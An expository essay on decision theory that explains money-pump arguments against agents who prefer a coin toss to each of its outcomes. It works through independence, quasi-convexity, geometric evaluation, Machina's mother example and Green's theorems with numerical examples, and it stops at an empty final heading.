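# Money pumps against agents that prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes

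## What it means to prefer a lottery to its outcomes, and what a money pump is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences should fit together and what the agent should choose given those preferences. The agent is usually a person, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) allows it to be any entity that can deliberate and act. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox view, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest average value, weighting each possible result by its probability.

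Some agents would rather toss a coin between two options than take either one outright, a preference that no such average can reproduce. A mother with one treat and two children may prefer the coin toss, as may a married couple who must settle in one city but want different ones. The reason for tossing the coin seems to lapse once it has landed, so an outsider might then be able to get the agent to pay to change its mind. A money pump is a series of offers that exploits a pattern of preferences like this. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that the pattern is irrational.

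### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, or mixture, yields one of several options with stated probabilities. The notation pA + (1 − p)B means the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may be lotteries themselves. In the standard theory, we multiply the probabilities to get a single lottery over final results, so a lottery that yields R on both heads and tails is the same as R.

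Utility is a number for how much an agent wants something, and it is defined by the agent's preferences among lotteries. In the Stanford entry's example, an agent choosing a holiday ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. If Amsterdam has utility 0, Cardiff has utility 1, and the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its results, each multiplied by its probability.

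It takes two lines to show that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results:

EU(½A + ½B) = ½u(A) + ½u(B)

½u(A) + ½u(B) ≤ the larger of u(A) and u(B)

The expected utility of a coin toss between A and B is an average of u(A) and u(B), weighted by the probability of each, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two, even if the coin is biased. When u(A) and u(B) are equal, the toss is as good as either outcome, so an expected-utility maximizer may well toss a coin to break the tie, but it would not pay to do so.

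### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit some expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two prospects. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that for any prospect ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. The remaining axiom is independence: a preference between two prospects must not change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect. With "A ⪯ B" for "B is at least as good as A":

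if A ⪯ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ⪯ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p.

Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee should like "tea on heads, water on tails" at least as much as "coffee on heads, water on tails". Both gambles give water on tails, so only the heads branch should matter. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom*, which argues against the axiom, explains that it forces preferences to be linear in the probabilities, meaning that the value of a mixture must lie on the straight line between the values of the things mixed.

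A preference for mixing always breaks this axiom. Suppose B is at least as good as A, and put B itself in the place of the third prospect C. Independence then gives

pA + (1 − p)B ⪯ pB + (1 − p)B = B,

so the mixture can be no better than B.

An agent can violate the independence axiom without preferring a lottery to each of its outcomes. The Allais paradox, the axiom's most famous counterexample, is such a case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair differs from the first only in replacing a 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, so the reversal violates independence. Some theories that accommodate this pattern, such as the weighted linear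 utility theory that Bottomley and Williamson defended in 2024, still require an agent who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent between either option and a coin toss between them.

### Geometric evaluation, and the options L and R

One rule that produces a preference for mixing comes from agents made up of several parties. A composite agent consists of parties with different utilities, and its choices follow one rule for combining them. Under geometric evaluation the rule is to take the expected utility of each party and then the geometric mean across parties. For two parties with equal weight and utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the value of a prospect is

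V = √(EU₁ × EU₂),

where EU₁ is the first party's expected utility and EU₂ the second's. A geometric mean is high when both numbers are respectable and collapses when either comes near zero, so the rule favours balance.

Take two options. L gives the parties utilities of (0.9, 0.1), and R gives them (0.1, 0.9). Each has the value √0.09 = 0.3. A fair toss between them gives each party an expected utility of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and so has the value √0.25 = 0.5. The composite agent is indifferent between L and R and strictly prefers the toss to both. A biased coin also beats either option, by less:

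| Chance of L | First party's expected utility | Second party's expected utility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The agent values the toss at 0.5 because it averages each party's utility over the coin before taking the geometric mean. If it took the geometric mean within each result first and then averaged over the coin, the toss would come out at ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.3, no better than L or R. The value of 0.5 therefore applies only before the coin lands. Afterwards one party has 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the agent values that result at 0.3. An agent that used the arithmetic mean of the two parties' utilities would value L, R and the toss all at 0.5 and would have no reason to prefer the toss.

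In this example, a fee lowers both parties' utilities by the same amount. A fee of 0.05 lowers the value of the toss from 0.5 to 0.45. It changes L from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.05), which has a value of about 0.21, so the same fee lowers the agent's value more when the parties' utilities are far apart. The largest fee that keeps every utility on the scale is 0.1, and with that fee the toss is still worth 0.4, more than L or R without a fee. Treating the two parties' losses as equal is a stipulation because, as the Stanford entry points out, preferences over lotteries fix a person's utilities only up to the choice of zero and unit, and do not determine how one person's unit compares with another's. Changing one party's unit multiplies every value by the same factor and so leaves the geometric ranking unchanged, but moving a party's zero point can change the ranking.

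The geometric evaluator violates independence. L and R are equally good, so independence requires them to remain equally good when each is mixed half and half with R. But half L and half R has the value 0.5, while half R and half R is just R, with the value 0.3. The evaluator satisfies the three other axioms because its values are numbers, so it can compare any two prospects and its ranking has no cycles, and because those values change smoothly with the probabilities.

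The conflict does not depend on the exact tie between L and R. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, separates several versions of independence. The weakest requires only that an agent that strictly prefers X to Y not strictly prefer the mixture containing Y to the matching mixture containing X. If a fee of 0.01 is charged to each party on L alone, L becomes (0.89, 0.09), with a value of about 0.28, and the agent strictly prefers R. But half of this reduced L and half R gives the parties (0.495, 0.495), with a value of 0.495, which still beats half R and half R at 0.3. The geometric evaluator therefore violates even the weakest version.

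### Quasi-convexity

Preferences are quasi-convex if no mixture is ever better than the best of the things mixed. That is, if A ⪯ B, then pA + (1 − p)B ⪯ B. An agent has a preference for mixing exactly when its preferences violate this condition. The short proof above shows that independence implies quasi-convexity. The preferences over L and R violate quasi-convexity because the mixture has value 0.5, while the best option in it has value 0.3.

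Quasi-convexity is easy to confuse with what economists call convex preferences, which is nearly the opposite condition. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) defines a preference as convex if a mixture of two options is always at least as good as the worse one. An expected-utility maximizer satisfies both conditions because it always ranks a mixture between its components. A geometric evaluator has convex preferences but violates quasi-convexity.

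Quah and Tang also mention that convex preferences over risky prospects can arise when a decision maker entertains several utility functions and wants to choose cautiously among them. Such preferences therefore don't require geometric evaluation. An agent that ranked prospects by the lower of the two parties' expected utilities would put L and R at 0.1 and the toss at 0.5, an even stronger preference for mixing than under geometric evaluation. The arguments about exploitation mostly concern this shared preference for mixing and need no particular formula, though a formula helps in setting prices.

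### What a money pump is

A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent when made, that leaves the agent worse off than another course available to it throughout. The outsider who makes the offers is called the exploiter. The usual example involves cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's version, a candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but he prefers the assistant professorship, with its much higher salary, to the full professorship. The dean charges him $20 to move from full to assistant, another $20 to move to associate, and another $20 to move back to full. The candidate then has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

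The money represents anything the agent would rather not lose. The result is awkward for the candidate because he could have kept the same contract without paying. An agent that loses a fair bet has not been money-pumped, because no available option was sure to leave it better off. The exploiter also relies on the assumption that someone who strictly prefers one contract to another should still prefer it at some small price. The candidate prefers the toss to L by a wide margin, 0.5 against 0.3.

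Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, applied this way of thinking to lotteries. He studied a process in which some of a person's uncertainty resolves and someone then offers the person a new lottery in place of the remaining uncertainty. Green asked what restrictions preferences must satisfy if no such process can leave the person with a distribution of wealth plainly inferior to the original one, and how those restrictions relate to independence and quasi-convexity.

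### Decision trees and three kinds of agent

Whether an agent accepts the offers depends on how it reasons about a series of choices, which decision theorists draw as a tree. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, and a coin or other random device picks one with known probabilities at each chance node. Each path ends in a result. The dean's scheme has three choice nodes in a row and no chance nodes. Any scheme with L, R and the toss between them needs at least one chance node, for the coin.

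A myopic agent considers each offer as if no other would follow. It compares what it holds with what it could swap for, and at the dean's desk it pays three times. Writers on the subject often use "naive" as a synonym for "myopic", but Gustafsson distinguishes the two. His naive chooser compares all the plans available in the tree and starts on the one it likes best, without considering whether it will later abandon that plan. In the Stanford entry's example, a naive Ulysses sets out to sail past the sirens untied and continue home, although he has every reason to expect that he will stop at their island.

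A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when choosing now. A sophisticated Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast. The agent reasons by backward induction. It starts at the last choice node, works out what it would do there, and treats that result as what the branch leading to the node really offers. Then it moves back one node and repeats.

Suppose the candidate knows the dean's whole scheme in advance. If he accepted the second offer, he would hold the associate contract and would pay at the third offer to return to the full professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with the full professorship and $60 less. He prefers the assistant post to that, so he would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer would then leave him with the assistant post for $20. He prefers that to his original contract, so he accepts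 the first offer and pays only once.

So foresight defeats this pump, but the candidate's cyclic preferences still leave him open to exploitation, because the dean can rearrange the tree. Gustafsson and the textbook chapter *Risk* both describe a version with the payment at the start. The candidate may pay a small sum to keep the full professorship, which ends the process. If he refuses, he may take the associate post, and if he refuses that too, he chooses between the full and the assistant posts. He knows he would choose the assistant post at the last node, so he would take the associate post one step earlier. He therefore pays at the outset, since he prefers the full professorship, even minus the payment, to the associate post. He could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing both offers and then choosing it.

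Backward induction in this form assumes what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which means that how an agent should choose at a node depends only on the parts of the tree it can still reach. A resolute agent violates this assumption by adopting the plan that looks best at the start and carrying it out, even where a fresh evaluation would favour departing from it. Edward McClennen developed this idea in 1990, and those who defend it typically also defend preferences that violate independence. For the composite agent, the plan might be to toss a coin between L and R and take whichever option it selects. If the coin selects L, the resolute agent keeps L, and one of its reasons is that R had a chance of being selected before the coin landed.

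## First check: is the lottery itself preferred, or something it brings?

An agent may toss a coin because it wants the lottery itself, or because the toss brings something else, such as fairness between two people or secrecy from an opponent. The difference matters for a money pump because the exploiter makes the second offer after the coin has landed, and that offer succeeds only if the agent's reason for tossing no longer applies. Fairness and secrecy are reasons that can still apply after the toss, so the agent may refuse the offer.

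The first check is whether the agent still prefers the lottery to each of its outcomes once each outcome's description includes everything the agent cares about. If it does, it prefers the lottery itself, as the composite agent choosing between L and R does. Otherwise, the apparent preference came from an incomplete description, and a pump that relies on that description will fail.

### The mother's coin

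*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) contains the best-known test case, adapted from an example that Peter Diamond published in 1967. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she cannot divide. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either. She assigns heads to Abigail and tails to Benjamin, and the coin lands heads. She now prefers to give the treat to Abigail rather than Benjamin, and she does not want to toss again.

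If A is "Abigail gets the treat" and B is "Benjamin gets the treat", the mother is indifferent between A and B but strictly prefers ½A + ½B to either. Independence would make her indifferent among all three. On this description, she has a preference for mixing.

Her refusal to toss again is also puzzling under the same description. After the coin lands heads, she can still give the treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin or toss the coin, just as she could at the start. If only those options mattered, she would keep tossing and never hand over the treat. Someone who owned the only coin could charge her a penny a toss until her money ran out.

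Machina concluded that a rational agent may still care about branches of a decision tree that can no longer happen. The coin landed heads, but it could have landed tails, so Benjamin had his chance, which is a reason to let Abigail keep the treat. Machina therefore rejected decision-tree separability, the assumption that only what can still happen should affect a choice. Decision theorists also call this assumption consequentialism, which is different from the moral theory of that name.

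*On The Independence Axiom* credits Peter Hammond with showing in 1988 that an agent that always carries out its plans and satisfies consequentialism must also satisfy independence. An agent that violates independence but still carries out its plans must therefore violate consequentialism. Machina objected that money pumps assume consequentialism, which is the independence axiom applied to choices over time. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes this objection and finds it compelling. The objection counts against offering a money pump as neutral proof of independence, but someone can find consequentialism plausible without first accepting independence.

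### A treat won fairly

Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the mother never violated independence, and the philosopher James M. Joyce gave much the same reply in 1999. The mother clearly cares about distributing the treat fairly, since otherwise she would have no reason to toss. If that concern is rational, "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes, and a full description has to separate them:

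| What the mother does | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it to Abigail | Abigail gets it outright | Abigail gets it outright |
| Gives it to Benjamin | Benjamin gets it outright | Benjamin gets it outright |
| Tosses and abides by the result | Abigail wins it fairly | Benjamin wins it fairly |

The outcomes in the last row appear nowhere else in the table, so the toss is not a mixture of the other two options, and independence does not require the mother to rank all three equally. Suppose she assigns utility 1 to either child getting the treat outright and 1.2 to either child winning it fairly. The toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.2, so she prefers it as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. After heads, giving the treat to Abigail still has utility 1.2 for the mother. She would not pay to give it to Benjamin instead, because that would override a fair result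 and have lower utility. A second toss would be unfair to Abigail.

Machina and Gustafsson agree that an exploiter gets nothing from the mother, but they disagree about what her case proves. Machina considers it a counterexample to the assumption behind the pumps, while Gustafsson considers it an ordinary case of expected utility described in too little detail.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that people prefer the lottery because they value a chance of a good for its own sake, and a half-chance is often worth more than half as much as the good itself. Suppose that a chance q of the treat is worth √q to a child. Half-chances for two children are then worth about 0.71 each, or 1.41 together, while a sure treat for one child and nothing for the other is worth 1. They leave open whether to accommodate this preference by giving up the axiom or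 by including the chances in the descriptions of the outcomes.

They also describe a harder case, in which keeping to the result of the toss means giving out less of the good. A decision maker can give a good to one person outright, or toss a coin between two others, with the winner getting slightly less of it, say 0.95 instead of 1. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, she could still give the whole good to the first person, and if she looks only at the amounts, she will abandon the result and do so. If she foresees this, she has no reason to toss.

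Bradley and Stefánsson argue that someone who values chances would keep to the result of the toss, because the toss benefited both people, including the one who lost, and diverting the good afterwards would destroy that benefit. The decision maker violates consequentialism if the outcomes include only amounts of the good, since she is then acting on a benefit conferred in the past, but not if they also include the chances.

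The value of a toss depends on what the decision maker will do afterwards. The toss gives people a chance of receiving the good only if she will honour the result, so she cannot plan to divert the good from the winner and still have the benefit of the toss.

### How finely to divide outcomes

Redescribing outcomes can defend the mother's preference, but it can also defend anyone else's. The candidate with cyclic preferences over three contracts could claim that a contract he has paid for is a different outcome if he could have kept it for free. As Gustafsson points out, if there is no limit on how finely outcomes can be divided, every sequence of choices is compatible with every axiom, including independence, because any apparent violation disappears under a finer description.

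Readers argued this way in reply to *The Allais Paradox*, a forum post about the preference pattern of that name. The post describes an agent that pays a penny to set a switch to the riskier of two gambles before a die roll, and another penny to set it back afterwards. One reader would happily pay both pennies for certainty. Another suggested a utility function that always favours whichever option is called "1A". A third objected that "anything can be rational with a sufficiently weird utility function". People do at least care about certainty, but it is hard to see why anyone would care about the label "1A".

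The usual way to limit redescription is to distinguish outcomes only where a rational agent may care about the difference. Under Gustafsson's Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. John Broome earlier proposed distinguishing two outcomes if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. The two rules give different results if some outcomes are so unlike that a rational agent must neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Broome's rule would count such outcomes as the same, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

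Gustafsson considers an objection to his own principle. You cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but you can taste the difference between one and three. If you must be indifferent between cups whenever you cannot taste a difference, the principle counts one lump as the same outcome as two, and two as the same as three, but one as different from three. He replies that you can tell the cups apart indirectly. For example, you can tell one lump from two because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps do not.

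These rules prevent the axiom from becoming empty, but to apply them you must judge what it is rational to care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would let an agent care about anything, and cites Broome's argument that without some such restriction the requirements of rationality would place no real constraint on agents. He allows the mother to care about fairness. But he thinks it is irrational to care about having followed a plan, or having avoided a money pump, for its own sake, because neither fact gives you a reason once the alternatives are no longer available.

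A critic should challenge that contrast. How Abigail won the treat is also a fact about the past, which the mother can no longer change. If the mother may care about that fact, why may another agent not care about having kept to its plan? One possible answer is that the toss concerns two children to whom she still owes fair treatment, while other people may have no claim on an agent's private plan. That answer relies on a judgement about values that does not follow from the axioms.

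*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) takes up the same question by asking whether an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects help define its ends, or matter only because of the outcomes those prospects may lead to. It argues that the usual case for the axiom fails either way. If the agent values the prospect in its own right, no series of choices it makes can show that it is irrational.

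Fuller descriptions also restrict what an exploiter can offer. An outcome that includes its own history can occur only in decision trees that contain that history. Nobody can sell the mother "Abigail wins the treat fairly" without a toss, so nobody can build a pump that needs that outcome as a sure option.

### Tossing a coin to stay unpredictable

An agent can also want a coin purely as a means. Suppose it plays a zero-sum game in which it chooses a or b and its opponent chooses c or d. The opponent can predict the agent's policy, perhaps from long experience of playing against it, and picks the reply that leaves the agent with least, but it cannot predict the result of a fair coin flip.

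| Agent's policy | Average payoff against c | Average payoff against d | Payoff after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Always b | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Even mix of a and b | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

The agent prefers b to a, and prefers the even mix to both. It even seems to violate the weakest version of independence. It strictly prefers b to a, but when it mixes each of them half and half with b, it prefers the mixture containing a, by 2 to 1. (The even mix is not its best policy. Playing a with probability 3/7 guarantees 16/7, or about 2.29.)

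The violation disappears once the description includes the opponent's reply. "Always a" leads to a payoff of 0 and "always b" to a payoff of 1, so an even lottery over those two results would be worth 0.5. The secret coin leads to 0 or 4, because the opponent replies to it with c. Neither sure policy leads to 4, so the coin is not a lottery over their results, and the agent is maximizing its expected payoff.

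Suppose an exploiter tries to pump the agent, whose switch is set to b. For 0.1, the exploiter offers to toss a coin and turn the switch to a if it lands heads. The agent accepts, since 1.9 is more than 1. The coin lands heads, and the exploiter offers to turn the switch back to b for another 0.1. The agent refuses. The toss was valuable because the opponent could not tell which move was coming, and it still cannot. If the agent were disposed to buy its way back to b after every heads, its policy would in effect be "always b". The opponent would predict that and play d, leaving the agent with 1 minus the fees.

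The coin's result gives the agent no new reason to reopen the choice. The opponent is now playing c, against which b pays 4 and a pays 0, but the agent knew before the toss that b does better against c. If the opponent's prediction covers the swap, the agent loses by swapping. If the prediction somehow missed the swap, the agent would finish with 4 minus 0.2, far more than the 1 it started with, so the exploiter's offer would have helped it.

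If the opponent sees the coin, it plays c after a and d after b, and the toss is worth only 0.5. After heads the agent would pay 0.1 to return to b, but it would not have paid for the toss if it had known that the opponent would see the coin. The exploiter can collect both fees only by hiding this from the agent, and a loss caused by missing information does not show that the agent's preferences are at fault.

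Sometimes an agent prefers a lottery only while it doesn't know the result. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, red and black in unknown proportions, and there is a prize for correctly naming the colour of the next ball drawn. If r balls are red, letting a fair coin choose the colour gives a ½ × r/10 + ½ × (10 − r)/10 = ½ chance of winning, whatever r is. An agent that dislikes unknown chances may prefer this to naming either colour itself. But once it learns that the coin chose red, its chance of winning is r/10, which is unknown. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that such an agent would rather not learn how the coin landed. Unlike the mother, it has a reason to toss again as soon as it finds out.

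### Questions to put to the agent

**Would it toss again?** The mother would not toss again. The player in the game would not pay for a second secret toss, because it would leave the player with the same even mix. A geometric evaluator that assesses its position afresh would pay, because it ranks another toss, even with a small fee, above the L it holds. If an agent would toss again, that suggests whatever it wanted from the toss ended when the coin landed.

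**Would it pay to swap the selected option for the other one?** This test is informative only if the other option is slightly better. An agent that is indifferent between L and R will refuse to pay for a swap whatever its reason for tossing the coin, so its refusal doesn't reveal that reason. If the coin has selected an L that is slightly worse for each party, a geometric evaluator choosing afresh will pay a little for R. A mother who cares about fairness will not take the treat from Abigail after she wins the toss just because Benjamin would enjoy it very slightly more. If the agent pays, it is acting on its ranking of the options again, and an exploiter can use that.

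**Does it matter who saw the coin, and when?** If the agent minds only that an opponent might see the result, it is using the coin to stay unpredictable. If the agent doesn't want to see the result either, like the bettor at the urn, it benefits only while it doesn't know the result, and an exploiter can end the benefit by showing it the coin. If the coin is there for fairness, the mother must decide which child gets heads before she knows the result, but afterwards anyone may look.

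**If the agent refuses to reopen the choice, what is its reason?** A resolute composite agent turns down the same offers as the mother, so we can't tell them apart by the refusal alone. If the agent's reason is something a rational agent may care about, such as a fair result or a secret move, that should be included in the outcomes before checking whether any preference for mixing remains. If its only reason is that it had planned to accept the result of the coin toss, then under Gustafsson's rule the plan does not belong in the outcomes, and the preference for mixing is genuine.

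## Building a pump against an agent that does not look ahead

An agent that prefers a coin toss to each of its outcomes will give up something certain to get the toss. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds only one of the outcomes, and it will trade that for something certain worth less than what it gave up. Green built a general procedure on these two trades. Economists had long repeated that an outsider could induce anyone who violates independence to "make book against himself", meaning to accept a series of bets that loses money overall. As far as Green knew, nobody had written the argument down, and he considered it incorrect as it stood. He worked out which violations an outsider can exploit, and from what starting point.

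### The procedure

Green's exploiter knows the agent's preferences and can do two things. The exploiter can present a risk as a lottery that resolves in stages while the agent watches, and between stages can offer to replace whatever the agent still faces with something else. Against a preference for mixing, the procedure runs like this:

1. The agent holds something certain. The exploiter offers in exchange a two-stage lottery that the agent likes at least as much.
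2. The first stage resolves, and the agent now holds one of the things mixed.
3. The exploiter offers to replace that with something certain that the agent likes at least as much.

Green calls a series of replacements acceptable if the agent likes each one at least as much as what it holds when the offer comes. This comparison leaves out later offers, so the definition describes a myopic agent.

He assumes that the agent's preferences are continuous and that the agent always prefers a lottery to any other that it stochastically dominates. One lottery dominates another if, for every amount of money, it has at least as good a chance of paying at least that much, and for some amount it has a better chance. For example, $10 for certain dominates a coin toss between $10 and $9. Under these assumptions, every lottery F has a certainty equivalent, c(F), the sure amount that the agent likes exactly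 as much as F.

### Why it works on every preference for mixing

Green's Theorem 4 covers any agent whose preferences are not quasi-convex. For any such agent, the proof constructs an acceptable series of replacements that starts from some sure amount w and leaves the agent with a prospect that w dominates.

1. Because the preferences are not quasi-convex, there are two lotteries F₁ and F₂ and a mixture of them, F = aF₁ + (1 − a)F₂, that the agent strictly prefers to both. By continuity, we can choose lotteries with finitely many possible results.
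2. Let the agent start with w = c(F).
3. Offer the agent F in two stages. The first stage yields F₁ with probability a and F₂ otherwise. Multiplying out the probabilities gives F, which the agent likes as much as w, so it accepts.
4. The first stage resolves. If the agent now holds F₁, offer it c(F₁). If it holds F₂, offer it c(F₂). The agent likes the sure amount as much as the lottery in its hands, so it accepts again.

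With "∼" for indifference and "≺" for "is worse than", the agent's own ranking is

c(F₁) ∼ F₁ ≺ F ∼ w and c(F₂) ∼ F₂ ≺ F ∼ w.

The agent ranks the sure amounts of money c(F₁) and c(F₂) below w. Since it prefers more money to less, both amounts are smaller than w, so the agent has lost money whichever way the first stage resolved.

The agent is only indifferent at each step of this proof, so it could refuse either trade. The exploiter can make it strictly prefer to accept both by starting it with slightly less than w and offering slightly more than c(F₁) or c(F₂) at the end. Because F is strictly better than F₁ and F₂, w is greater than both c(F₁) and c(F₂), so these changes can be small enough that the agent still finishes with less than it had.

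The theorem shows only that some starting point exists. An agent with a preference for mixing can have a level of wealth from which no such series begins, and an exploiter who cannot choose the starting point has to find lotteries that fit the agent's current wealth.

### From a compromise of 0.49 to one of 0.31

A numerical example adapted from Green applies the procedure to the composite agent choosing between L and R. The example replaces Green's sure amounts of money with compromises, options that give both parties the same utility for certain. Under geometric evaluation, a compromise of (x, x) has the value √(x × x) = x, so it can serve as a certainty equivalent. The agent likes the fair toss between L and R exactly as much as a compromise of 0.50, and likes L or R alone exactly as much as a compromise of 0.30.

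| Stage | What the agent holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A compromise of (0.49, 0.49) | 0.49 |
| After the first swap | A fair toss between L and R | 0.50 |
| After the coin lands | (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) | 0.30 |
| After the second swap | A compromise of (0.31, 0.31) | 0.31 |

The agent strictly prefers each swap by 0.01. Both parties lose 0.18 for certain, and they could have kept 0.49 by refusing the first offer. The pump works with any starting compromise below 0.50 and any final one above 0.30, so the exploiter can take almost 0.20 from each party. The exploiter can take less if the coin is biased. If L has a 25% chance, the toss is worth 0.46, and the exploiter can take almost 0.16 from each.

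Suppose that each party's utility is its dollars divided by 100. The exploiter takes $49 from each party, $98 in all, and hands over a ticket that will pay $90 to the winner of a coin toss and $10 to the loser. The exploiter is now $2 down, because the ticket commits it to paying out $100. After the toss, it buys back the ticket by paying each party $31, or $62 in all, and finishes $36 ahead. This second trade leaves the winner $59 worse off and the loser $21 better off. The composite agent's rule favours the trade, although the winner would refuse it if they could.

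The exploiter can then repeat the scheme with smaller prizes. Suppose the new options give the parties (0.57, 0.06) and (0.06, 0.57). The agent values a fair toss between them at 0.315, so it trades its 0.31 for the toss. After the coin lands, the agent values the option it holds at about 0.185, so it accepts a compromise worth 0.19. Each round leaves the parties with a little over 60% of what they had before it.

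Telling the agent about all the offers in advance would not necessarily protect it from the pump. A naive chooser, which does not predict its own later choices, plans to take the toss and refuse the second swap because that is the best plan, worth 0.50. After the coin lands, it plans again, and its best plan is now to swap.

### Selling the toss again and again

The exploiter can also keep selling tosses without using compromises. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, point out that someone who prefers a toss to each of its results seems to have reason to toss again as soon as the coin lands. Suppose the composite agent holds L and every toss costs each party 0.05.

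| Tosses bought | What each party expected before the last toss | Winner's and loser's utilities after it | Value after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No toss yet | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.85 and 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 and 0 | 0 |

The agent buys the first toss because 0.45 is more than 0.30. After the coin lands, the agent holds something worth 0.21, and a second toss at the same price offers 0.40. The second purchase looks even better to the agent than the first, with a gain of 0.19 instead of 0.15. The sales stop after the second toss because the losing party has nothing left, and another fee would take that party below the bottom of the scale.

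A lower price would not raise the exploiter's total. At 0.01 a toss, the exploiter could sell ten tosses instead of two, but would still collect only 0.10 from each party because the loser starts with only 0.10. An exploiter who charged only the winner could keep selling.

The parties' loss is harder to see here than in the pump from 0.49 to 0.31, because the party that lost the first toss may win the second and finish with 0.80, far above the 0.05 it held in between. The loss is relative to buying one toss and stopping. Buying one toss or two gives the same even chance of L and R, but the second fee leaves each party with 0.05 less. Half the time, the second toss gives the agent the option it already had.

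Dekel and colleagues also mention a worse case, in which the person prefers the toss to X and prefers X to Y. Someone who reassesses the options after the toss would then never accept Y when the coin selects it. An exploiter can use this to make the loss certain again. Let X be R, which is worth 0.30, and let Y be the slightly reduced L from earlier, which gives the parties (0.89, 0.09) and is worth about 0.28. The agent starts with R.

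The exploiter offers the agent a coin toss between the reduced L and R for 0.02 from each party. Each party expects 0.475 after the fee, so the agent accepts. If the coin selects R, the agent is back where it started, except that each party is 0.02 poorer. If the coin selects the reduced L, the agent holds (0.87, 0.07) after the fee, worth about 0.247. The exploiter then offers to replace it with R for another 0.005 from each party. That would give them (0.075, 0.875), worth about 0.256, so the agent accepts and ends up with R again, with each party 0.025 poorer in total.

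### Which agents are safe when they start with something certain

Green's Theorem 3 is the converse of Theorem 4. If an agent with quasi-convex preferences starts with a sure amount w, no acceptable series of replacements leaves it with a prospect that w dominates.

The proof follows the agent down its most favourable branch. Suppose the agent gives up w for a lottery that it likes at least as much. By quasi-convexity, at least one result of the first stage is at least as good as the whole lottery, and so as w. If the agent gets that result, it will trade it only for something it likes at least as much. If the replacement is another lottery, at least one of its results is again at least as good as the whole, and so on until the offers run out.

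This branch has some chance of occurring, and at the end of it the agent holds something at least as good as w. A prospect that paid less than w in every case could not be that good, so the exploiter cannot guarantee a loss. Green goes a step further and infers that the agent has some chance of more than w, in which case w cannot dominate the final prospect. (He skips the possibility that the favourable branch ends in exactly w while other branches end in less. His assumptions exclude it, because with quasi-convexity they imply that mixing something with anything strictly worse gives something strictly worse. The agent would have refused an offer on the way there.)

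Together, the two theorems show that a preference for mixing is exactly the violation of independence that an exploiter can use against a myopic agent that starts with something certain. People who choose as in the Allais paradox are safe when they start with something certain if their preferences are quasi-convex. Green's Theorem 2 shows that an exploiter can still exploit such agents from some risky starting positions if it can observe how the initial risk turns out. Green therefore saw his results as a strong argument for quasi-convexity and only a qualified one for full independence.

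The argument for quasi-convexity is only as strong as its assumption that the agent ranks what it holds after the coin lands just as it would have ranked it at the start. Dekel and colleagues compare Green's conclusion with others that rest on different assumptions about choices over time. Machina's approach puts no restriction on preferences. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* concludes that a mixture must always rank between the things mixed, which is stricter than Green's conclusion. Hammond's conclusion is stricter still and allows only expected utility preferences.

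Some people may have the preference that Green's procedure exploits. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) offered people the same pairs of lotteries repeatedly and replicated an earlier finding that their choices keep varying. Neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained the variation, which was greater when some salient features, such as the probabilities of extreme results, favored one lottery and others favored the other. This fits deliberate randomizing, though people can also vary their choices because they are indifferent.

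### Agents that dislike mixing

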